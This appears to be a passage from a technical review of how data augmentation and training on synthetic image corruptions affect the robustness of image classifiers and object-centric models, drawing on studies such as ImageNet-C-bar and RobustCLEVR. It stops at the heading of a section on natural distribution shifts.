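The Fourier transform expresses any picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves change quickly and carry fine detail, such as the texture of fur. Ordinary photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so the noise disturbs fine detail proportionally the most. Many types of blur also affect mainly fine detail. Fog and low contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

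Yin and colleagues suggest that noise training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This should make it more robust to corruptions that damage fine detail but less robust to those that damage broad patterns. Fine detail can help an ordinary classifier identify images. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with only high frequencies reached 50% accuracy, even though people could barely see anything in them.

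Their results with noise training fit this explanation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, adding noise to every picture.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
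| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 69.8% | 66.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Noise training lowered accuracy on six of the 15 corruption types that Yin and colleagues tested with CIFAR-10, but average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.9%. Mean corruption error fell only from 100 to 98.3. This score averages the ratios of the network's error rates to those of a reference network, which here was the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. On fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 28.1%, a ratio of 2.8, which cancelled much of the score's improvement from noise corruptions.

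Two further tests support the explanation more directly. In one, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern to each picture and measured how many mistakes it caused. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

In the other test, they trained a network without noise but filtered fine detail out of every picture before the network received it. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. On noise, fog and contrast, removing fine detail had the same kind of effect as training with noise. On ImageNet, filtering out the low frequencies instead raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6%.

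Training on noise can reduce accuracy on fog by much less than in these experiments. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network lost about ten percentage points, but Rusak and colleagues' lost only two. This is probably because Rusak and colleagues kept half of the training images clean, though the two groups also trained their networks differently and used separately prepared versions of the test images.

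The frequencies in a corruption do not fully explain whether training on it protects against another. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", which was random except that its strength at each frequency matched that of fog. This training reduced accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because photographs contain so much of their information in the low frequencies.

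Training on a varied set of alterations avoided most of these losses. AutoAugment is a mixture of image alterations that a search program chose because it improved accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, since both are test corruptions, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with the remaining alterations. Accuracy rose to 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast. Of the 15 corruption types, accuracy fell only on pixelation, from 73.2% to 70.7%.

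It is less clear how new the test corruptions were to this network, since some of the remaining alterations may resemble them. Rusak and colleagues noticed this problem in AugMix, which includes posterisation (reducing the number of colours). Posterised pictures look similar to ones with JPEG damage.

### Measuring how similar two alterations are

In 2021, Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on different simple alterations and tested them on motion blur, which was not one of the training alterations. Networks trained on geometric alterations did much better than a network trained on clean pictures, but training on colour changes did not help. The training program for the geometric alterations sometimes laid several shifted copies of a picture over one another, which looks like motion blur.

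To measure such similarities, they used a network trained with only the usual cropped and mirrored pictures. The last layer before the network's answer describes each picture $x$ with a list of numbers, or features, written $\hat f(x)$. If $t$ is an alteration, such as a particular blur, then $\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)$ is the change it causes in the features. Averaging this change over a sample of pictures $D_S$ gives

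$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

Each alteration thus becomes a point in feature space. Two alterations are similar if their points are close together, even if the programs that produce them have nothing in common.

A training method normally uses many alterations, and a corruption also varies from picture to picture. One way to compare them is to measure the distance between their averages. Write $\mu_a$ for the average of $f(a)$ over the training alterations $a$, and $\mu_c$ for the average of $f(c)$ over the versions $c$ of the corruption. The distance is then

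$$d_{\text{MMD}}=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_c\rVert.$$

The average can be misleading when the training corruptions are varied. Suppose each corruption is a point on a line, with motion blur at 0 and impulse noise at 10. If half of the training images have motion blur and half have impulse noise, the average is 5, which is far from impulse noise even though half of the images contain it.

Mintun and colleagues therefore measure the distance to the closest training alteration in a random sample $A$. They call it the minimal sample distance:

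$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\lVert f(a)-\mu_c\rVert.$$

In the example on the line, this distance is 0 if the sample contains any impulse noise. Each sample had 100,000 alterations, so even if only 0.1% of the training alterations were impulse noise, a sample would contain about 100 of them.

The minimal sample distance is useful only if a network can learn from a small share of similar pictures. To check this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they lowered the share of impulse noise in the training mixture, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error rate and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero.

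This is encouraging for an engineer whose camera only rarely produces a corruption, but a tiny share of the training pictures can still be a large number. With similar training settings, a network in another of their experiments saw about five million altered pictures, 1% of which would be 50,000. The program also creates new noise each time, whereas a network trained on 200 photographs, only one of which shows snow, sees the same snowy scene on every pass through the training set.

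Mintun and colleagues also tested how varied the alterations used in training need to be. They drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix and ranked them by similarity to the test corruptions. Training on about 1,000 chosen at random worked as well as the full method. About 100 of the most similar ones worked slightly better, but even the best selection improved accuracy by only around one percentage point. Choosing the least similar ones lowered accuracy by around five points. Including some similar alterations therefore mattered more than using them often.

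They then tested whether the distance predicts errors. They combined nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, in every possible way, which gives $2^9=512$ training schemes. For each scheme, they trained a network and measured its errors on CIFAR-10-C and the minimal sample distance to each corruption.

They then computed a rank correlation for each corruption. A value of 1 would mean that distance and error rank the schemes in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation between the rankings. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was highest for impulse noise at 0.90 and motion blur at 0.86. The exceptions were pixelation at 0.35, JPEG compression at 0.33 and brightness at 0.27. The pattern was similar when they computed the features with a different network.

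Variety alone could explain part of this correlation. A scheme with more alterations is more likely to include one close to any given corruption, and it might also improve robustness for other reasons. Results for individual alterations suggest that similarity also matters. Adding solarisation, which produces bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts mainly brought it closer to motion blur.

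Some of the benefit may not require training on the altered pictures. Mintun and colleagues took a normally trained network and used the altered pictures only to update its batch normalisation statistics, the averages and spreads that Schneider and colleagues recomputed from corrupted test images. The distance still predicted the errors, though less well than after full training.

The distance depends on a network's features, which do not always match what people see. This may be why training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise in 2018, although the two look alike. The distance can also be large between other similar corruptions. For example, blue noise sample scatters dark pixels over a picture much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, but the distance between them is large.

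### Results on a set of dissimilar corruptions

If data augmentation works mainly through similarity to the test corruptions, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should lose some of their advantage on corruptions unlike the ones in it. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test this. They wrote programs for 30 new corruptions and chose the ten that were farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. The new set includes checkerboard patterns, sparkles and distortion like that seen through rippling water.

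They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C. They settled on the selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The table shows the results for seven methods. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the picture, Stylized-ImageNet gives pictures new artistic styles, and DeepAugment alters the internal signals of a network that processes the picture.

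| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-C, in points | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
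| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost equal on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. The more varied methods generally kept more of their gains. The gains for ANT and DeepAugment are less certain, because Mintun and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained with different settings.

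Mintun and colleagues tested five other models whose robustness did not come mainly from data augmentation. Their error did not consistently rise on the new corruptions, so these corruptions were not simply harder. For example, the error of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, while the error of a ResNeXt trained on much more data rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

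ANT, the noise-training method from Rusak and colleagues, lowered the error on the "blue noise sample" corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%, but it lowered the average error on the other nine corruptions only from 56.5% to 55.9%. Results varied among those nine. The error fell from 79.0% to 63.7% on a regular wave pattern but rose from 49.4% to 56.9% on checkerboards.

This is compatible with the gains Rusak and colleagues found on blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which affect fine detail, as noise does. ImageNet-C-bar contains fewer such corruptions. So noise training protects against more than noise, but its benefit on a benchmark depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

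The same is true of ImageNet-C-bar, which has only ten corruption types. If blue noise sample and checkerboard were left out, ordinary training would have an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%. AugMix would still have a small advantage, at 54.3%.

Mintun and colleagues compare training on altered images and testing on corrupted ones to an ordinary learning problem, in which the training alterations are the training data and the corruption types are the test data. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test examples. Researchers would normally tune a method on separate validation data, and the validation corruptions should be unlike those in the final test. The four extra types that ImageNet-C provides for tuning are too similar to the other 15.

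Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, one of the four, and no other corruption. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, even though speckle noise is not among the 15 test types. Roughly three quarters of the total gain came from the three noise types, on which accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points on average. On the other 12 types, it rose by only about two.

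## Can corrupted images in the training set make a model less robust?

Training a classifier on a corruption usually makes it better at handling that corruption, and Yang and colleagues write that data augmentation "consistently improves robustness". Drenkow and Unberath reported the opposite in RobustCLEVR for models that learn without labels. When a small share of the training images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, most of these models did worse on corrupted images than models trained only on clean ones.

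The published scores suggest that the largest differences may come from unstable training, not from the corrupted images. If corrupted images do generally make models less robust, an engineer who trains on everything a camera records might do better to discard them.

### How object-centric models find objects

RobustCLEVR tests object-centric models, which learn without labels to split a scene into separate objects. Such a model typically has a fixed number $K$ of components, often called slots. For each component $k$, it produces a picture $x_k$ and a mask $m_k$, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. At each pixel, the weights of all the components add up to 1. The model then combines the masked pictures into a reconstruction of the original picture $x$:

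$$\hat x=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\odot x_k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Training reduces the squared difference $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ or a similar measure. Many methods add a penalty that limits how much information each component can store.

This objective doesn't refer to objects. Researchers hope that a component with limited storage can describe one whole red cube more easily than half a cube and part of a sphere. This often works for plain, single-coloured objects. In *ClevrTex*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) gave the objects and backgrounds realistic textures and found that the models struggled, partly because they tend to group pixels by colour.

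A model can reconstruct a scene well without separating its objects, for example if one component reconstructs most of it. On the textured scenes, the GNM method separated objects best even though it had one of the largest reconstruction errors. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing details may help with separating objects.

Drenkow and Unberath tested six methods, using code from *ClevrTex*. IODINE, eMORL and GENESISv2 assign each pixel to a component. GNM, SPACE and SPAIR instead look for small patches that contain objects and place them on a separate background.

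To score a method, they compare its regions with the true ones. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to an object and $G$ is the set that the object really covers, their intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}.$$

Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and the model's region includes 80 of them and 20 others. Together they cover 120 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 80/120, or about 0.67. The mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the regions in a scene, and a perfect score is 1. Many earlier studies scored only the pixels belonging to objects. Karazija and colleagues preferred mIoU because it also shows whether a model mistakes background for part of an object.

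### The RobustCLEVR experiment

RobustCLEVR is based on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey background. Drenkow and Unberath rendered similar scenes with eight types of corruption: Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, clouds, noise, glare, lens distortion and gamma. Gamma changes brightness unevenly, affecting the middle tones most.

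In their first three experiments, they trained models on clean scenes and varied how they sampled the test corruptions. In the fourth, they put corruptions into the training data. For each method, they trained one model on 50,000 clean scenes and another on a mixture of the same size. Each corruption type had a probability of 0.01 in the mixture, so about 500 scenes had each type and about 46,000 were clean.

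They tested the models on two sets of pictures. The first used the training mixture's distribution of severities, with many mild corruptions and a few strong ones. This tests long-tail robustness, since the corruptions are in distribution but rare. The second spread the severities evenly over a fixed range, which is a distribution shift. Both tests score each corruption type separately, so a corruption that is rare in training is still fully tested.

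The table gives selected mIoU scores from the first test set. The last column is the average score across the seven corruption types, excluding glare, for which Drenkow and Unberath give results.

| Method | Training scenes | Clean | Blur | Clouds | Gamma | Lens distortion | Average of seven corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | Clean | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.130 | 0.191 |
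| GENESISv2 | Mixed | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.185 | 0.196 | 0.121 | 0.175 |
| GNM | Clean | 0.550 | 0.466 | 0.243 | 0.493 | 0.247 | 0.384 |
| GNM | Mixed | 0.543 | 0.456 | 0.231 | 0.367 | 0.246 | 0.360 |
| IODINE | Clean | 0.647 | 0.627 | 0.303 | 0.275 | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| IODINE | Mixed | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.155 | 0.239 |
| SPACE | Clean | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| SPACE | Mixed | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.386 | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.517 |
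| SPAIR | Clean | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.475 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.484 |
| SPAIR | Mixed | 0.708 | 0.682 | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.230 | 0.547 |
| eMORL | Clean | 0.411 | 0.397 | 0.318 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.311 |
| eMORL | Mixed | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.170 | 0.219 | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Drenkow and Unberath conclude that corrupted training scenes generally seem to reduce robustness for every method except SPACE. They also conclude that training on in-distribution corruptions does not guarantee greater robustness.

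Excluding SPACE, mixed training gave a lower score in 58 of 70 comparisons (five methods, seven corruptions and two test sets), a higher score in 11 and the same score in one. This seems to support the claim that mixed training makes models less robust, but the 70 comparisons come from only five pairs of trained models. A model that is bad at separating objects will score low on almost every corruption, so the comparisons are far from independent.

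### Absolute and relative robustness

A model's absolute robustness is its score on corrupted images. Its relative robustness is the share of its clean score that it keeps when the images are corrupted. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative measure to compare vision transformer designs trained and tested on corrupted images. It reports each design's accuracy as a percentage of that design's accuracy on clean data.

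The two measures give different results for IODINE. Mixed training made it worse at separating objects in general, but corruptions then reduced its score by a smaller proportion. Its score fell from 0.647 to 0.288 on clean pictures and from 0.627 to 0.274 on blurred ones, though it rose slightly on gamma, from 0.275 to 0.290. Averaged over the seven corruptions, IODINE kept 67% of its clean score after clean training and 83% after mixed training.

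Relative robustness also rose for eMORL (from 76% to 88%), SPAIR (68% to 77%) and GENESISv2 (85% to 90%). It fell for GNM, from 70% to 66%.

Like the relative corruption error on ImageNet-C, these percentages can make a weak model look robust. The SPACE model trained on clean images scores 100%, although it is the worst model in the table. This effect probably explains some of the apparent improvement in IODINE and eMORL.

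Models are easier to compare when they are about equally good on clean pictures. Mixed training lowered the clean scores of SPAIR and GNM by less than 0.01. SPAIR's score rose from 0.290 to 0.624 on gamma and from 0.475 to 0.578 on clouds, while its scores on the other five corruptions changed by at most 0.006. GNM's score fell from 0.493 to 0.367 on gamma and changed by at most 0.012 on the other corruptions.

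The second test set gave similar results. After training on about 500 gamma pictures, SPAIR rose from 0.241 to 0.615 on gamma, and GNM fell from 0.423 to 0.297.

### Training the same method twice can give very different models

The clean-trained SPACE model scored 0.123 on every kind of picture, which suggests that it divided scenes in much the same way regardless of what they showed. Its training had almost certainly failed. In the earlier RobustCLEVR experiments, SPACE scored about 0.51 after training on clean pictures, so clean data alone cannot explain the failure.

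Training begins with random numbers, and several methods also use randomness as they learn. Researchers can repeat training with different random seeds to see how much the results vary. Karazija and colleagues trained each method three times on CLEVR, using different seeds. They found that IODINE, eMORL and similar methods sometimes fail to use separate components for separate objects, and that SPACE is also unstable.

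For their first three experiments, Drenkow and Unberath trained three models per method and reported the one with the best score on clean images, because the scores varied so much. For the fourth, they describe only two models per method, one for each training set. The next table compares the two studies' scores on clean images. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Karazija and colleagues, mean of three runs | Earlier RobustCLEVR experiments, best of three | Fourth experiment, clean training | Fourth experiment, mixed training |
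|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | 0.095 ± 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.225 | 0.194 |
| GNM | 0.599 ± 0.037 | 0.61 | 0.550 | 0.543 |
| IODINE | 0.451 ± 0.179 | 0.66 | 0.647 | 0.288 |
| SPACE | 0.263 ± 0.129 | 0.51 | 0.123 | 0.732 |
| SPAIR | 0.660 ± 0.040 | 0.73 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| eMORL | 0.502 ± 0.226 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.411 | 0.197 |

IODINE, SPACE and eMORL had the largest changes in clean score in the fourth experiment, and they also varied most between runs in *ClevrTex*. One of IODINE's two scores in the fourth experiment is about one standard deviation above the *ClevrTex* mean, and the other is about one below. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, but a gap of this size could easily arise without any corrupted images.

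Mixed training appeared to halve eMORL's clean score, from 0.411 to 0.197, but low scores are common for eMORL even without corrupted training pictures. In the earlier experiments, the best of three eMORL models trained on clean pictures scored only about 0.2. Those models were trained on the public CLEVR training set instead of the newly rendered scenes, which may have affected their scores. Karazija and colleagues also report a single eMORL model, trained with updated code, that scored 0.220 on CLEVR.

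SPACE's improvement from 0.123 to 0.732 is also weak evidence that corrupted images help. Drenkow and Unberath were right to leave SPACE out of their general conclusion, but they should have been equally cautious about IODINE and eMORL. GENESISv2 is hard to judge because its clean scores range from 0.095 to 0.39 across experiments.

The results for SPAIR and GNM are more convincing. Both methods are fairly stable, and the earlier experiments, which used a similar test set, provide a rough check on the clean-trained models. Clean-trained SPAIR scored 0.31 on gamma and 0.49 on clouds in those experiments, compared with 0.290 and 0.475 in the fourth. Clean-trained GNM scored 0.52 on gamma, compared with 0.493 in the fourth. Because these scores are close, the clean-trained models in the fourth experiment are less likely to have been unusual. The mixed-trained models can't be checked this way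 because there was only one for each method.

SPAIR is good evidence that rare corrupted images can help a model that learns without labels. GNM is the best evidence that they can hurt, but only for one corruption. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with several seeds.

### How much rare corruptions count in training

Training normally minimises the average loss over all pictures. In the mixture, a share $\varepsilon=0.08$ of the pictures are corrupted. Write $L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$ for the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on clean pictures, and $L_{\text{corr}}(\theta)$ for its average loss on corrupted ones. Mixed training then minimises

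$$L(\theta)=0.92\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+0.08\,L_{\text{corr}}(\theta).$$

A single corruption type has a weight of only 0.01 in the total loss. If its loss is about as large as the loss on clean images, halving it lowers the total by about 0.5%. A slight improvement on clean images would lower the total by as much. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn about one rare corruption, which can explain why the gains from rare corruptions are small.

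It doesn't explain a loss. Suppose that training always found the best possible weights: $\theta_c$ for clean pictures alone and $\theta_m$ for the mixture. Since $\theta_c$ is best on clean pictures and $\theta_m$ is best on the mixture,

$$0\le L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_m)-L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_c)\le\frac{0.08}{0.92}\big(L_{\text{corr}}(\theta_c)-L_{\text{corr}}(\theta_m)\big).$$

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so mixed training could not increase the average loss on corrupted images. It could increase the loss on clean images, but by at most 8.7% of the reduction in loss on corrupted ones.

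In practice, training can still produce a worse model. It may not find the best weights, especially with methods as unstable as IODINE. The model may do well on its training scenes but worse on new ones. The loss on one type of corruption may rise even as the average over all eight falls. The loss also measures reconstruction, while mIoU measures how well the model separates objects, so the loss can improve while mIoU gets worse.

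A rare corruption can also contribute disproportionately to the average loss if its own loss is very large. In the earlier experiments, clean-trained IODINE had a mean squared error of about 50 on clean pictures and 1,720 on gamma pictures. With weights of 0.92 and 0.01, these errors would contribute about 46 and 17 to the average. But Drenkow and Unberath measured them against the clean version of each picture. A model that reconstructs its input has to match the gamma version instead, which may be much easier, so gamma's contribution could be far smaller.

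Like the street-sign classifier's errors in snow, SPAIR's improvement barely changes an average. Its gain of 0.334 on gamma adds about 0.003 to its average mIoU over images drawn from the mixture, while its loss of 0.008 on clean images subtracts about 0.007.

### Why corrupted pictures might do harm

Drenkow and Unberath suggest three possible reasons for the lower scores. One is that corrupted images contain less information about the objects in a scene. This is plausible for strong corruptions and could explain why the images help so little, but it is less clear why 4,000 uninformative images would worsen what a model learns from 46,000 good ones.

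The mixture also contains 8% fewer clean pictures, but this is unlikely to have more than halved IODINE's score. GNM and SPAIR did almost as well on clean pictures when trained with the smaller number. Researchers could check this by training the same methods on 46,000 clean scenes alone.

Corrupted images may make a model less robust if it is trained to reconstruct its input. The model can reduce its loss on a noisy picture by reproducing the noise, which doesn't help it separate the objects. Reproducing noise doesn't reduce a classifier's loss, because the correct answer for a noisy picture of a dog is still "dog". This could be one reason why Mintun and colleagues found that classifiers handled impulse noise well even when it made up only a tiny share of the training mixture. They suggest that networks can memorise rare examples.

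Training a model to reconstruct images can teach it features that are less useful for classification. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), Balestriero and LeCun separated images into the patterns that account for most of the variation between pixels and those that account for little. A classifier given only the patterns that account for 90% of the variation reached 45% accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. One given only the patterns that account for the least variation, 20% of the total, reached 55%. Reconstruction favours the first group because those patterns reduce the reconstruction error most.

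Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of models with almost the same reconstruction error but very different classification accuracy. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90% at a given reconstruction error. But reconstruction and classification conflicted much less for pictures without a background. The conflict may also be milder for CLEVR scenes, which have a plain grey background, although separating objects is a different task from classifying them.

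A different training target could remove the incentive to copy corruptions. Let $x$ be a clean picture, $x'$ its corrupted version, $f$ the part of the model that encodes a picture, $g$ the part that reconstructs it, and $d$ a measure of the difference between two pictures. The two kinds of training then minimise

$$\underbrace{d\big(g(f(x')),x'\big)}_{\text{copying}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{d\big(g(f(x')),x\big)}_{\text{denoising}}.$$

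Denoising raises a model's loss when the model reproduces the corruption, but requires a clean version of every corrupted picture. Clean versions are easy to make with a rendering program, but a camera in fog can't capture the same scene without fog.

Denoising does not always produce more useful features either. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear models, learning to remove Gaussian noise does not change how useful the features are for later classification. Hiding parts of the image can help, depending on the dataset and the size of the hidden patches. Their proof covers only the classification of clean images, so it doesn't establish whether denoising makes a model more robust to noisy ones.

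*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) trains a "student" network on another target. The student receives a distorted picture and learns to produce the features that a "teacher" network produces from the clean one. It came close to the teacher's features even with strong noise or blur, or with 90% of the pixels hidden. It also did better than a network that started from the same pretrained weights but learned from labels. Training on heavily distorted pictures can therefore work well with a suitable target, though handling unknown or mixed corruptions with a single student remains an open problem.

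The choice of target may also explain why mixed training did so little for lens distortion, which bends the whole picture. Drenkow and Unberath compare each model's regions with the true regions in the undistorted scene, so even a model that perfectly outlined the bent objects would lose points. The bent pictures don't show the model where the objects were before the distortion, so we should not expect 500 more of them to raise this score.

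Still, copying cannot fully explain the lower scores, because all six methods use reconstruction and SPAIR became much better on gamma and clouds. Drenkow and Unberath did not test whether the models trained on mixed data reproduced corruptions more faithfully, or whether a denoising target would have prevented the drops in score.

### Newer ways of finding objects

An earlier study had more favorable results for object-centric models. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) compared four methods on five datasets and found that they could still separate objects fairly well when a change affected the whole scene. It did not settle whether corrupted training images help or hurt robustness.

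General segmentation models are now better at finding objects than the six methods in RobustCLEVR. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that models such as HQES find objects far better than the latest slot-based methods, even in kinds of pictures they were not specially trained for. An engineer today could use such a model to avoid some of the older methods' instability.

Many newer slot-based methods work with the features of a large pretrained network instead of raw pixels. Training could then reward copying corruptions less, because a corruption may change the features much less than it changes the pixels. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared the features that DINOv2, one such network, produces for clean and degraded versions of 100 ImageNet pictures. The features stayed similar even when blur or reduced resolution had visibly damaged the picture.

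The effect of pretrained features also appears in robotics. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict how an action will change a scene so that a robot can plan. They compared three models: one with slots and one without, both using pretrained DINO features, and one trained from scratch. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, changes in the objects' appearance hurt the two models with DINO features much less than the one trained from scratch. The slot-based model did best, but its lead over the other DINO model was small, which suggests that pretrained features mattered more than slots. All three models failed when the shape of an object changed.

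These models were not trained on corrupted images, so their results are not evidence for or against the RobustCLEVR finding. Some newer methods would make that finding easier to test. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) reports an mIoU of 31.8% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points over three seeds. With so little variation, even a small effect of training on corrupted images would be visible.

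### Augmentation that harms particular classes

Stronger evidence that data augmentation can do harm comes from ordinary classifiers, although it concerns cropping rather than corruptions. Random cropping cuts out part of a training picture and enlarges it. In standard ImageNet training, the part can be as small as 8% of the picture. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, varied this minimum and averaged results over 20 trained ResNet-50s per setting, so a single bad run could not have produced the harm they found.

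Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes. Accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". A statistical test ruled out an improvement for 4.5% of the 1,000 classes at the 95% confidence level. That share was only 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are both newer designs.

Balestriero and colleagues explain this by saying that an alteration can preserve the label for one class but not for another. They tested six pretrained classifiers on crops of different sizes. For some classes, 8% of the picture was enough to recognise the object, while for others, accuracy began to fall when about half of the picture was missing. They found similar differences between classes when they covered part of a picture or changed its colours. If a crop no longer shows the object but keeps its label, a network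 that learns to match all its training labels must learn something false.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that part of the harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label, but the original dataset accepts only one. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by about 5% with the original labels but only 1% when any reasonable label counted as correct. By this fairer measure, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

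But some of the harm was real. Cropping a picture of a car may leave only a wheel, still labeled "car". The network then learns to classify wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and about 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

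This also explains why accuracy on the harmed classes still fell when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping pictures from those classes. In the example, the network would still see cropped cars that look like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for classes like "car", which the network had begun to predict too often. Changing 50 such classes raised accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%.

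Unlike crops, corruptions by definition leave the correct label unchanged. But strong blur can remove the details that distinguish a violin from a cello, so training on it might cause similar confusion. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C average over all classes, so they would not reveal this. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' mistakes class by class. This would work equally well for models trained on blur or fog.

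## Does training on synthetic corruptions help with real photographs?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used computer-generated corruptions. Photographs taken in real fog may look quite different from synthetic ones. In tests on real images, training on synthetic corruptions or other altered pictures has often helped, for example with blurry photographs, surgical smoke and driving in rain. But the gains can be much smaller than on synthetic corruptions, and in one test with a real camera, performance fell slightly.

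### Separating robustness from accuracy

As with the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a better score on real blurry photographs may simply come from a more accurate classifier. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and shifted test sets. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to the scores of 78 ImageNet models with no special training for robustness.

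Suppose that ordinary models typically score 68% on the shifted data if their standard accuracy is 80%, and 80% if it is 90%. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 percentage points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 80 = −4 points. Model B gets slightly more of the shifted images right than Model A does, but fewer than its standard accuracy would predict.

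A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so high effective robustness alone does not make a method useful. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attacker, did this on a set of video frames. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

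### Little benefit on most natural shifts

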